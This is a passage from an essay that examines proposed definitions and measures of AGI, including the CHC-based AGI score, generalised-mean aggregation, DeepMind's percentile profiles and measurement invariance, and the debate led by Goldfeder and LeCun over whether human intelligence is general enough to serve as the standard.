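which is 55% of the total. This first component corresponds to g. The second adds the vocabulary scores and subtracts the rotation scores. Its variance is 1 + 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 1, or 25% of the total, and it separates people who are better with words from people who are better with shapes. In real batteries, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component typically explains 40–60% of the variance.

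The psychologist John Carroll surveyed many factor-analytic studies and in 1993 described a three-level hierarchy of mental abilities. The top level is g, the second contains broad abilities such as stored knowledge and reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and the third contains dozens of narrow abilities such as scanning a page for a shape. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which combines this hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, now guides the design of most major intelligence tests.

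There is good evidence that g is a stable statistical pattern. Krakauer mentions that g factors from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95 and that g predicts job performance and educational attainment. It is much less clear whether g is a single thing in the mind. Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on many small processes. For example, if there are 100 independent processes and each test uses a random 50 of them, two tests will share about 25, and their scores will correlate at about 25/50 = 0.5. A battery of such tests would have a strong g factor even though no general capacity produced it.

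Neither reading makes g a measure of breadth. Krakauer stresses that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities there are. A population that could do only three things would have a g factor if people who were good at one were usually good at the others. Factor analysis also detects only abilities in which people differ. Nearly every adult can recognise a friend across the street, so scores on a test of this would hardly vary and would not correlate with anything. CHC theory therefore describes how people differ, and it may omit much of what they share, including many of the skills in Moravec's paradox.

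### The AGI score

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as varied and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They derived ten domains from CHC theory, gave each of them 10 points and assessed two of OpenAI's models:

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
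| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

This is a jagged profile, meaning that a system is far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others. GPT-5 got full marks for calculus but none for long-term memory storage, which includes tasks such as recalling the main conflict in a film it was shown the previous weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and note that developers often work around it by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each session, so that its working memory substitutes for long-term memory. They call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience.

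A zero in the table doesn't always mean that an ability is absent. GPT-4 got no points for theory of mind, although it had solved most of Kosinski's false-belief tasks. The assessors seem to have given points only for reaching a required standard. The standard for full marks is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, and that a college degree isn't enough. They give no measured score for adults, so we can't say whether a typical graduate would get 95% or 75%. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts of this kind lack robust comparisons with human performance.

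These results are from 2025. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there seems to be no published score for any 2026 model. Some of the progress since GPT-5 couldn't raise the total anyway. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics, so a model that helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher in that subject.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought the gap in memory remained. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him as saying that models are "kind of frozen and put out into the world" and need to keep learning from experience. He also spoke of "jagged intelligence", since the same models could win an olympiad gold medal and make mistakes in elementary mathematics.

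An up-to-date score would have been useful in September 2026, when Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared after the release of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definitions. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* points out that Marcus had helped write the 2025 definition but argued instead from ten requirements he had named in a bet.

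### How an average can hide a missing ability

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system with full marks in nine domains and zero in memory storage would score 90%, the same as a system with 90% in every domain, but the first would forget each conversation as soon as it ended. They recommend publishing the score in each domain along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter way of combining the scores. It uses the generalised mean of the n domain scores sᵢ,

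Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n]^(1/p),

where p controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of all the scores multiplied together. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which gives a minimum-score rule. The rules can disagree sharply about the same profile:

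| System | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten domains | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine domains, 30 in one | 93 | 89 | 30 |
| 100 in nine domains, 0 in one | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 in 2025 | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 with memory storage raised to 30 | 60 | 54 | 30 |

The last row follows a thought experiment by Fourati in which GPT-5 is given a modest memory. This adds 3 points to its average and 54 to its geometric mean. If memory is a bottleneck, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, the larger increase better describes the effect.

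Fourati's main measure averages Mₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. To avoid multiplying by zero, he replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth. He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5. The scores in the first table give about 15 with a floor of one millionth of full marks, but 39 with a floor of 1%. A tester can't tell from a few failed questions whether an ability is at 1% or one millionth, so the difference between 15 and 39 reflects only the choice of floor. Fourati also notes that his 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, but the scales are unrelated, so the match could easily be chance.

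A minimum-score rule needs no such floor, and it would have revealed the missing memory immediately. But it would have shown no progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and it would give zero to a person with Korsakoff's syndrome, whom many people would still call generally intelligent. Measurement error also lowers the minimum score. If a system's true score is 70 in every domain, but each measurement has a typical error of 5 points either way, the lowest of its ten results will average about 62.

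All these rules depend on how the domains are divided. The AGI score counts memory as three domains, on which GPT-5 averages about 27%. If it counted memory as one domain with that average, GPT-5's total would rise from 57 to about 65 without any change in the model. Theory of mind is worth only 2 points, as part of reasoning, so a machine that could do everything except predict what a mistaken colleague will do could score 98. Even the minimum-score rule would give it 80, because it would still earn four-fifths of the points for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that equal weights are just one reasonable choice. They chose equal weights to reward breadth, but these reward breadth only across the listed domains.

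### DeepMind's percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues do not combine scores into a single total. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing how sure to be of an answer, and executive functions include planning and suppressing habits. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. Burnell and colleagues leave out processing speed, to which Hendrycks and colleagues gave 10 points, and would measure it separately because a machine's speed depends partly on its hardware and network.

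Their procedure has three steps. Testers give the system many tasks for each faculty, using questions that have never been public and that an independent party has checked. They then give the same tasks to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. Finally, they calculate the percentage of the sample that the system beats on each faculty. The educational requirement makes sense for tasks that assume schooling, but it excludes adults like many of the farmers Luria interviewed.

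A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the sample on each one, and a system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone. A simple model shows that the difference is larger than it may sound. Suppose a person's score on each faculty is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that faculty, all drawn independently from the same bell curve around zero. Any two faculties then correlate at 0.5. A person is above the median on all ten if every specific part is higher than the negative of the shared part. This happens when the negative of the shared part is the lowest of eleven numbers drawn from the same bell curve, which has a 1 in 11 chance.

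So only about 9% of people would reach even the median on all ten faculties, and by symmetry another 9% would fall below it on all ten. If a machine scored exactly at the median on every faculty, everyone outside that second group, about 91% of people, would beat it on at least one. If it scored at the 99th percentile on every faculty, only about 7% of people would beat it on any of them, and roughly one person in 100,000 would match it on all ten, so a practical sample probably wouldn't include such a person.

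The same model suggests that people have uneven profiles too, with a typical person's best and worst faculties about 2.2 standard deviations apart, or 33 points on the usual IQ scale. GPT-5's profile was strange because it combined full marks with zero, and because it was weak at something almost everyone can do.

Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample will capture the full range of human ability, so a system with the 99th-percentile profile would need further study. They consider requiring a system to beat the best person in the sample, but point out that the uncertainty of a maximum is difficult to estimate. Even the 99th percentile depends on the ten or so best people in a sample of 1,000.

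Their profiles describe hypothetical systems, and nobody seems to have published a full profile of a real one since. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the faculties where existing tests have the largest gaps. Entries closed in April, and Google promised to announce the winners on 1 June. Good new tests would help, but the framework also requires a large sample of people to take them, which would probably cost more than developing the tests.

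### The ball, the colleague and the theorem

The two proposals differ a good deal in what they do with the three abilities this discussion began with:

| Ability | AGI score | DeepMind's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a ball | Leaves out motor skill | Motor control is part of generation |
| Predicting a colleague | Theory of mind is worth 2 of the 10 points for reasoning | Theory of mind is part of social cognition, a full faculty |
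| Proving a theorem | Mathematics is a full domain | Mathematics is divided between reasoning and problem solving |

Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and actuators. Their AGI score includes reaction time and a test of judging whether the events in a video are physically plausible. But a fielder's skill consists largely of moving so that the ball's image behaves in a certain way, and neither test measures that.

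DeepMind's framework includes more of the abilities needed to catch a ball, but lists them separately. It puts detecting motion and judging depth under perception, knowing how gravity works under problem solving, and controlling the body under generation. Burnell and colleagues also separate the ability to carry out a movement from the ability to decide which movement to make. That distinction suits a surgeon who plans an operation the day before, but a fielder decides and moves at the same time. A robot could do well on each ability and still fail to catch the ball. The framework has a composite faculty for dealing with other people, but none for combining sight and movement.

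The AGI score's example question for theory of mind covers only whether Mary is likely to know that the crisps are mouldy. *SimpleToM* showed that a model can get this right and still fail to predict what she will do. A machine could therefore get full marks on a battery of such questions without being tested on whether it can predict a colleague's behaviour. DeepMind's definition includes predicting and explaining behaviour, and social cognition also covers reading faces, cooperation and negotiation. This leaves more scope for testing prediction, though how much the ability affects a profile will depend on the tests.

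The AGI score covers mathematics best. It tests arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, all of which a well-educated adult might have studied, but none requires finding a new proof. DeepMind's framework comes closer to testing this with "knowledge discovery", the ability to generate new hypotheses and solutions to scientific questions. However, a random sample of 1,000 adults would probably contain no research mathematicians, so even the 99th percentile would fall well short of what they can do.

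### Whether a test measures the same thing in a machine

A vocabulary test of 40 words can estimate how many thousands of words a person knows, because the person hasn't seen the list. Someone who had memorised it could get full marks but know few other words. Language models may well have seen the list, since many tests and their answers are on the internet. Suppose a model can solve half of all problems of one kind, but 40 of the 100 questions on the test were in its training data. It may get those 40 right from memory and solve half of the other 60, for a score of 70. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rephrasing questions to expose memorisation, and accuse some companies of training on material very similar to the tests. Keeping the questions private, as Burnell and colleagues propose, is safer.

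Even if the questions were private, a test might not measure ability in the same way in machines as in people. Psychologists say a test has measurement invariance between two groups if equally able members of either group have the same chance of each score. In the simplest case, the expected score is τ + λη, where η is the ability, λ is how much the expected score rises with each unit of ability, and τ is the expected score when η is zero. A fair comparison of scores requires τ and λ to be the same in both groups. Suppose they are 20 and 0.8 for people but 50 and 0.3 for machines. A person and a machine with an ability of 40 would score 52 and 62, but with an ability of 80 they would score 84 and 74. The machine would look better at the lower ability and worse at the higher one, so adding a fixed number of points to either group's scores couldn't make the comparison fair.

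GPT-4's results include a likely example. It got full marks for writing but none on a letter-recognition test that included guessing the missing letter in "do_r". Almost anyone who can write a good paragraph can fill in that letter. GPT-4 struggled because it received text as tokens, which hide the letters inside them. In a child, the same failure would suggest that reading and writing will be difficult.

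Two groups can also get the same score on one set of tasks and very different scores on a harder set. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) fits curves to the chance of success on tasks of different lengths. The chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = 0.5^((t/t₅₀)ᵏ),

where t₅₀ is the length at which half of all attempts succeed. The paper puts k at about 0.68 for current language models and 0.36 for people. On tasks ten times longer than t₅₀, the formula gives success rates of about 4% for a model and 20% for people. A tester who compared them only at t₅₀ would think them equal. The human curve depends on just two data points, so the exact gap is doubtful, but a comparison at a single difficulty clearly can't be enough.

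To test for invariance properly, researchers would give the same battery to many people and many machines, and check whether the scores have the same structure in both groups. *CogGym* (2026), a large-scale project for comparing human and machine cognition, describes the overall match between models' behaviour and people's as unresolved. Krakauer's study does part of this test for machines, applying principal component analysis to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, with each model treated as a person and each of 14 AI benchmarks as a test.

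The benchmark scores had a very strong g factor. Across the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 correlations were positive, averaging 0.82. On a core set of five benchmarks, which 19 models had taken, the first component explained 90% of the variance, far more than the 40–60% usual in people. But Krakauer points out that models aren't a sample in the way people are. Companies build each model to improve on the last, train models on overlapping text and aim for high scores on known benchmarks. Early models did badly on everything and later ones did well, which would produce positive correlations by itself. After he removed the trend over time, the first component still explained 77%. An earlier study of 591 models, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, found about 66% and concluded that "achievement" was a better word than "intelligence" for what the tests measured.

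The "fall" in Krakauer's title is less certain. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months and 64% among later ones. Krakauer connects the decline with the arrival of models trained to reason at length, which improved more at some tasks than at others. That is plausible, but the 64% figure comes from only four models, which he says is too few to confirm a second factor. If four models had unrelated scores on four tests, the first component would still explain about 60% of the variance on average. Scores on some of the benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves little variation except noise.

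Krakauer also removes g from the five core benchmarks and correlates the remaining scores. Seven of the ten correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as evidence of specialised abilities that g had masked. Most of this effect follows automatically from removing g. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to g, so removing it leaves each model with five scores that add up to nearly zero, and five such scores have an average correlation of about −0.25 whatever they measure.

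Competition mathematics still correlates with doctoral-level science questions (0.59), and school arithmetic problems with writing computer code (0.53). The AGI score, following CHC theory, would instead put school arithmetic and competition mathematics in the same domain. If this pattern holds with more models, machines' abilities are grouped differently from people's, and a high score in one part of a human domain would be a poor guide to performance in the rest of it.

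## Is human ability general enough to be the standard?

Hendrycks, Burnell and their colleagues took people as the standard and worked out how to measure machines against them. Goldfeder and colleagues, in their paper of February 2026, think this standard is a mistake because human intelligence is too specialised to be a model of generality. One co-author is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks intelligence comes down to predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan. But he denies that people can do this for more than a narrow range of problems, which conflicts with premise 2 and with using people as a yardstick.

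### Reasons for choosing people

One reason for using human ability as the standard is that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, a view Goldfeder et al. attribute to Hendrycks et al. and Morris et al. A single example proves that general intelligence is possible, but it can't show which of its features matter. For example, someone who had only seen birds fly might include feathers in the definition of flight.

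Nilsson's employment test and OpenAI's definition of AGI use the human standard for a different reason, which is that machines are meant to do human work. A company that wants a machine to replace a receptionist has to compare it with a receptionist, however general a receptionist's abilities are. The human standard is also practical for Hendrycks and Burnell, because psychologists have a century of tests and scores for people, and testers can recruit more people when they need them. Nobody has anything similar for an ideal general intelligence. Even Goldfeder and colleagues accept that human performance can be a useful reference point in the early stages of development.

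Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more ambitious reason by comparing people with the peregrine falcon and the sperm whale. Neither animal would survive attempting the other's feat, but people have outdone both. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that we owe this success to our versatile minds and not to special instincts. They add that a mouse can learn a maze, but people can learn stranger and more complicated things and are better at combining what they know.

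This argument tests people on what falcons and whales do best, so the tasks weren't chosen to favour humans. However, aircraft and submarines are collective achievements. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, attribute human achievement largely to "communities of knowledge", in which each person relies heavily on knowledge that only others have. Writing allowed these communities to become global. Pothos and Widdows find the other ingredients of our greatest accomplishments, including invention and complex inference, in many animals, and conclude that human intelligence doesn't differ in kind from animal intelligence.

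If they are right, the example of submarines makes the gap in versatility between one human mind and one animal mind look larger than it is. But a child still needs an unusual ability to learn before she can join a community of knowledge, and a falcon with access to the same knowledge would not learn engineering.

If people turned out to be specialists, it would make much less sense to treat them as our example of general intelligence. We could still compare a machine receptionist with a human one, and psychologists could still use their tests.

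### The case that people are specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish two reasons for calling people general. One is that an ordinary educated adult can do a wide range of things, such as planning, walking and thinking abstractly. The other is that human intelligence can specialise in any task, such as medicine, plumbing or chess. They find both reasons circular, because each defines generality by what people do and then presents people as the model of it. By the same reasoning, if a test battery covered flying in the dark, hanging upside down and finding moths by echo, bats would count as general and people as narrow.

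This is a fair criticism of any battery of only human tasks. It has less force against the argument about the falcon and the whale, because the tasks in that argument come from other species.

Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that an educated adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose a symphony like Beethoven. These are limits on the depth of a person's abilities, and they are little evidence about breadth. Someone who plays poor chess, cooks decent meals and speaks two languages has a broad range of abilities, even if specialists are much better at each one.

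They use Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time, to show that people can't specialise in just anything. Ordinary computers now beat him easily, and writing a program that does so isn't particularly difficult. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. The Decoder quotes LeCun as saying of human chess ability, "We suck". He blames this on our memory being too small to explore the tree of possible moves. A typical position offers about 35 moves, which gives about 1.5 million possible sequences for the next four moves (two by each player) and about 1.8 billion for the next six. A computer can examine a large number of these sequences, but a person can consider only a few.

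The example does show that people can't reach the highest known level at every task they practise. But it doesn't establish an objective scale on which Carlsen is bad. Nobody has solved chess or knows how far the best programs are from perfect play, so the programs too can be called good only by comparison with other players.

People can dive deeper than whales in submarines and play better chess than Carlsen by running a chess program, but they can do neither without tools. It would therefore be inconsistent to credit people with the submarine's dives but not the chess program's play, or the reverse. Yudkowsky and Soares are careful to say only that people can't reach superhuman levels of chess unaided.

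Goldfeder and colleagues say we seem general to ourselves because we can't perceive our own blind spots. LeCun made the same point in a talk reported in Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*, using the truism that the problems we can imagine are the ones we can imagine. This is a good reason to distrust our impression that we can think about anything, but it doesn't tell us how large the blind spots are. People can also discover some of them indirectly. For example, nobody can see ultraviolet light, but Johann Ritter detected it in 1801 by noticing that silver chloride darkened just beyond the violet end of a spectrum. People also discovered the human limits that Goldfeder and colleagues give as examples, including those in echolocation and chess.

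### Counting what a mind could learn

LeCun has tried to put a number on the blind spot. His argument is easiest to follow with a small case. Suppose a forecaster knows only whether a day is cloudy and whether it is windy, and has to say whether it will rain. There are four kinds of day. A rule for forecasting rain has to give an answer for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ kinds of day, and the number of possible rules, or functions, is

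2^(2ⁿ).

Three facts allow 256 rules, and ten allow more than 10³⁰⁸.

A memory of b bits has only 2ᵇ possible states. If each state makes its owner follow one rule, the owner can follow at most 2ᵇ of the 2^(2ⁿ) possible rules, or a fraction 2^(b − 2ⁿ) of them. To be able to follow every possible rule, it needs at least 2ⁿ bits.

Even if a human brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, a generous estimate, it could not store a separate yes-or-no answer for every pattern of 50 black or white squares, because there are 2⁵⁰, or about 1.13 × 10¹⁵, such patterns. In AI Podcast Clips' *Yann LeCun*, LeCun applies the argument to vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each carries one bit, there are 2 to the power of a million possible images, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of ways to sort those images into two groups is 2 to the power of that number, and the visual cortex can compute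 only a tiny fraction of them.

The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every finite system. A memory that stored one bit in each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe would still be too small for some rules about a picture of 17 by 17 black or white squares, because such a rule can take about 10⁸⁷ bits. The count is also a poor way to compare finite minds. By this measure, a brain with 10¹⁵ bits of memory is only slightly broader than one with a thousandth as much, because the first can hold any rule on up to 49 facts and the second any rule on up to 39.

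*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 LessWrong post, makes a similar argument about Turing machines, which are idealised computers with unlimited memory. People would probably be hopeless at predicting what a complicated one chosen at random would do, so the post concludes that they are "very far from being general intelligences". A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict random Turing machines.

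### Why most of the functions don't matter

The count gives every rule the same weight, although nearly all of them are useless. With 20 yes-or-no facts, a typical rule has no description much shorter than a full list of its answers, which takes about a million bits, one for each possible case. Knowing all but one of the answers doesn't help someone predict the last. Such a rule has no pattern to understand, so the only way to apply it is to look up the answer.

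By contrast, the rule "say yes if more than half the facts are true" takes one line to write. The rules people need in ordinary life, such as which clouds bring rain or which faces belong to friends, also seem to be much simpler than a random table. The same physical laws apply everywhere, and things mostly affect what is near them. A mind adapted to these regularities is specialised in the mathematical sense, but for the same world that machines will have to deal with.

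Accepting rules that are nearly right would only slightly reduce the memory needed. With 20 facts, a memory that had to come within 1% of every possible rule would still need at least about 964,000 bits, compared with 1,048,576 for an exact match. A finite mind can manage because it will never have to learn most of the rules.

LeCun comes close to this point when he compares our knowledge of the world to our knowledge of a gas. We can measure a gas's pressure and temperature and predict how they will change if we compress it, but we don't know what each molecule is doing. Physicists call this missing information entropy. LeCun uses the comparison to show how little we grasp, but an engineer can design a working engine without knowing where any molecule is, and a machine couldn't track them all either.

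A thought experiment from the same interview is better evidence about people in particular. Suppose a device in front of your eyes scrambled all the pixels you see in the same random way every time. LeCun is certain that your visual cortex couldn't cope, because points that are close together in the world would now reach distant, unconnected neurons. Yet the scrambled picture contains the same information as the original. A computer program could in principle work out which pixels were originally close together from how often they change at the same time, and put them back in order.

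If LeCun is right, this is a regular problem that a program can learn and an unaided person can't. That would be evidence of a human limitation, which the counting argument lacks. People do learn to get around in goggles that turn the world upside down, but those goggles keep neighbouring points together. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* suggests more generally that we can master a new domain only if it maps easily onto a form our minds naturally work in. This would explain why a graph is much easier to understand than the table of figures behind it.

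### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which concerns learning from examples. Suppose the forecaster has seen three of the four kinds of day. It rained on cloudy days, both windy and still, and stayed dry on clear, windy ones. She now has to forecast a clear, still day. Only two of the sixteen rules fit what she has seen, one in which clear, still days are dry and one in which they are wet. If both rules are equally likely, the sensible forecast of dry weather has a 50% chance of being right, the same as a forecast of rain. This is true whatever she saw on the first three kinds of day, so every method of forecasting the fourth kind of day is right half the time, averaged over all sixteen rules.

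Majumdar (2026) states in *The Relativity of AGI* that every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged uniformly over all possible functions. A learner can beat chance only by assuming something about the world, and it will do worse than chance where the assumption is false.

It follows that no learner is best at every conceivable problem, and that anyone who calls a learner general should say which range of problems they mean. This doesn't mean that all learners are equally good in the actual world, or that people are especially narrow, because the average gives as much weight to a world where past weather is no guide to the future as to one where it is.

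*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* calls the theorem uninteresting because we only need an intelligence that does well in most environments, not all of them. This isn't quite right if every function counts equally. If someone has to answer 100 yes-or-no questions about cases she hasn't seen, any method she uses will get 60 or more right for only about 3% of the possible functions. The argument would be stronger if the requirement were success in most of the environments we are likely to meet, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

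Goldfeder and colleagues make a related argument about energy. A system that spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should beat it. The argument assumes that each task has to be learned separately, but learning to read once makes a child better at history, cooking and chess problems. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning one task can help with others that share its structure, but warn of "negative transfer", in which learning one task makes a system worse at another.

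The 2014 LessWrong post uses invented numbers to show when a specialist mind would be better than a generalist. It rates each mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and multiplies the three ratings to get its power. A generalist rated 10 on all three has a power of 1,000, while a specialist rated 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. But if the same effort could produce a generalist rated 20 on all three, the generalist would have a power of 8,000. Which is better therefore depends on how much effort each kind of mind takes to build, and that can't be worked out from the no-free-lunch theorem.

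### Hassabis's reply

After LeCun's remarks on a podcast in late 2025, Google DeepMind's Hassabis publicly accused him of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, The Decoder reports. Hassabis granted that any finite system must specialise somewhat in the problems it is learning. He used "general" to mean that a system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He called human brains and large AI models approximate Turing machines in this sense. He also found it remarkable that people had invented chess at all, with brains that had evolved for hunting and gathering.

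Goldfeder and colleagues answer that they haven't confused the two ideas, because they deny that people have either kind of intelligence. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines. If they are, people still have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

Someone with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computer program by hand, but time is a serious limit in practice. At one step a second, she would need about 32 years to carry out a billion steps, which a computer can finish in one second. Carrying out a program is also much easier than discovering it. A clerk can calculate the tides by following written instructions without learning how the tides work.

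Hassabis's criterion is also too easy to meet. With unlimited memory, any cheap programmable computer could carry out every possible computation, and it could learn anything computable with a slow enough learning program. LeCun's count sets a standard that no finite system could meet. Neither criterion distinguishes a person from a mouse, or a broad AI system from a narrow one. Yudkowsky and Soares's view that generality comes in degrees is more helpful.

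### Which people, and whose choice of tasks

Majumdar objects that "human-level" doesn't define anything, because "human" names no fixed comparator. People differ in culture, education and access to tools. There is no standard set of tasks to compare them on, no agreed way to combine the results and no fixed limit on time or resources. Majumdar therefore treats AGI as a relation between an agent, a family of tasks, a way of scoring them, a budget and a distribution μ, which determines how often each task comes up. The agent's average performance is

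G = E[Π(τ, A; B)],

where Π is the score of agent A on task τ with budget B, and the average E is over tasks drawn from μ.

The choice of distribution can change which of two agents looks more capable. Suppose a person scores 0.9 at catching balls, 0.8 at predicting colleagues and 0.1 at proving theorems, while a machine scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9:

| Share of balls, colleagues and theorems | Person | Machine |
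|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 0.39 | 0.80 |

Majumdar proves that a guarantee covering every possible distribution can be no higher than the agent's score on its worst task, which is 0.1 for the person and 0.2 for the machine.

The proof that generality is relative uses two distributions of tasks, one consisting entirely of a task the agent does well and the other entirely of a task it does badly. This shows that the choice of distribution matters in principle, but not that reasonable distributions would give different results.

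Majumdar also overstates the result that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy generality. This is true only of an agent that already fails as many tasks as the standard allows. If the standard allows an agent to fail 5% of its tasks, and it currently fails none, one has to replace more than 5% of the tasks to make it fall short.

Majumdar is right that a claim to match "humans" is incomplete until someone says which humans and on what tasks. But the claim can be completed, and Burnell and colleagues' testing procedure supplies nearly everything that Majumdar's formula requires. The complaint therefore applies only to vague human standards.

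In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) observes that whoever sets the definition of AGI also determines when people can say it has arrived, which can affect company valuations and trigger regulation. He tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he finds that the claim holds only under definitions based on performance. Definitions based on psychological test profiles or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not support it, and those based on economic value gave no clear answer. He chose the definitions and scored them himself, so the result is more an illustration than a measurement.

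Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from it, who checks it and who may revise it. Huang, who declared that AGI had arrived, runs a company that sells AI chips, and Hassabis runs one that is trying to build AGI. An author's interest in the result doesn't make a definition wrong, but it is a reason to want an outside check, as it would be for a safety standard written by the firm it regulates.

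Critics of the term also have interests. In a talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun said his group at Meta preferred the name "Advanced Machine Intelligence", or AMI, because human intelligence is specialised. He now works at AMI Labs. In their paper, he and Goldfeder recommend systems that build internal models of the world, an approach LeCun has long favoured.

### The dispute without the word "general"

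Much of the argument is about what the word "general" means. LeCun, Hassabis, Yudkowsky and Soares all accept that nobody can learn every computable task in a human lifetime. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that people can accomplish or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". People who accept both statements can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether to call humans general.

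Goldfeder and colleagues' main objection to Hendrycks's definition of AGI is that it is inconsistent, because it is presented as a definition of general intelligence but measures human abilities. Renaming it "human-range AI" would remove the inconsistency without changing the test. They reply that words matter when they set a field's goal, because the belief that people are general has encouraged researchers to try to imitate them. That could well be true, but then the problem is the goal, and a different name wouldn't fix it.

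They also reject Morris and colleagues' definition as impossible to achieve with finite resources. This fits badly with their own view that human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible. Finite human brains already have those abilities, so limited resources can't by themselves prevent a machine from matching them.

Premise 2 is only that people predict well across an unusually large number of domains, not that they are general in any absolute sense. Neither the counting argument nor the no-free-lunch theorem compares people with anything else, so neither contradicts it. Premise 3 is also comparative, so a specialist with the widest range yet known would still be the best available standard.

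People disagree about how far human learning reaches beyond the problems our ancestors faced. Goldfeder and colleagues say that we adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks we evolved to address. A commenter on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* offers apparent counterexamples in the hundreds or thousands of new fields people have specialised in, such as chemical engineering and programming. The post's author replies that this took society a long time and depended on building on past knowledge.

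No human achievement could refute the claim if every new skill, such as programming, counts as reusing an evolved ability, perhaps for language or planning. A better test would be to choose problems in advance that are regular enough for some machine to learn, such as the scrambled pixels, and see how many of them people can learn too. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence appears when someone solves new problems without prior training. By that criterion, the first people to design a submarine showed real intelligence.

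Whether specialists beat generalists is also a question of fact. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that an AI that folds both proteins and laundry won't match a specialist at either. AlphaFold supports their prediction, because its designers built it only to predict the shapes of proteins and it made dramatic progress at that task. Centaur is evidence against it, because this single model predicted people's choices better than specialised models in all but one experiment. Goldfeder and colleagues allow an exception for a broad system that contains specialised parts and sends each task to the right one. The exception is reasonable, but it makes their prediction hard to test, because they could describe almost any successful generalist as a collection of specialised parts.

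## Standards that do not start from human tasks

If people are too specialised to be a model of generality, researchers need a different standard. They have proposed several, based on mathematics, task difficulty or speed of learning. Premise 3 is only that people are the best standard available, so any of these would undermine it if it worked better than the human range.

### Universal intelligence

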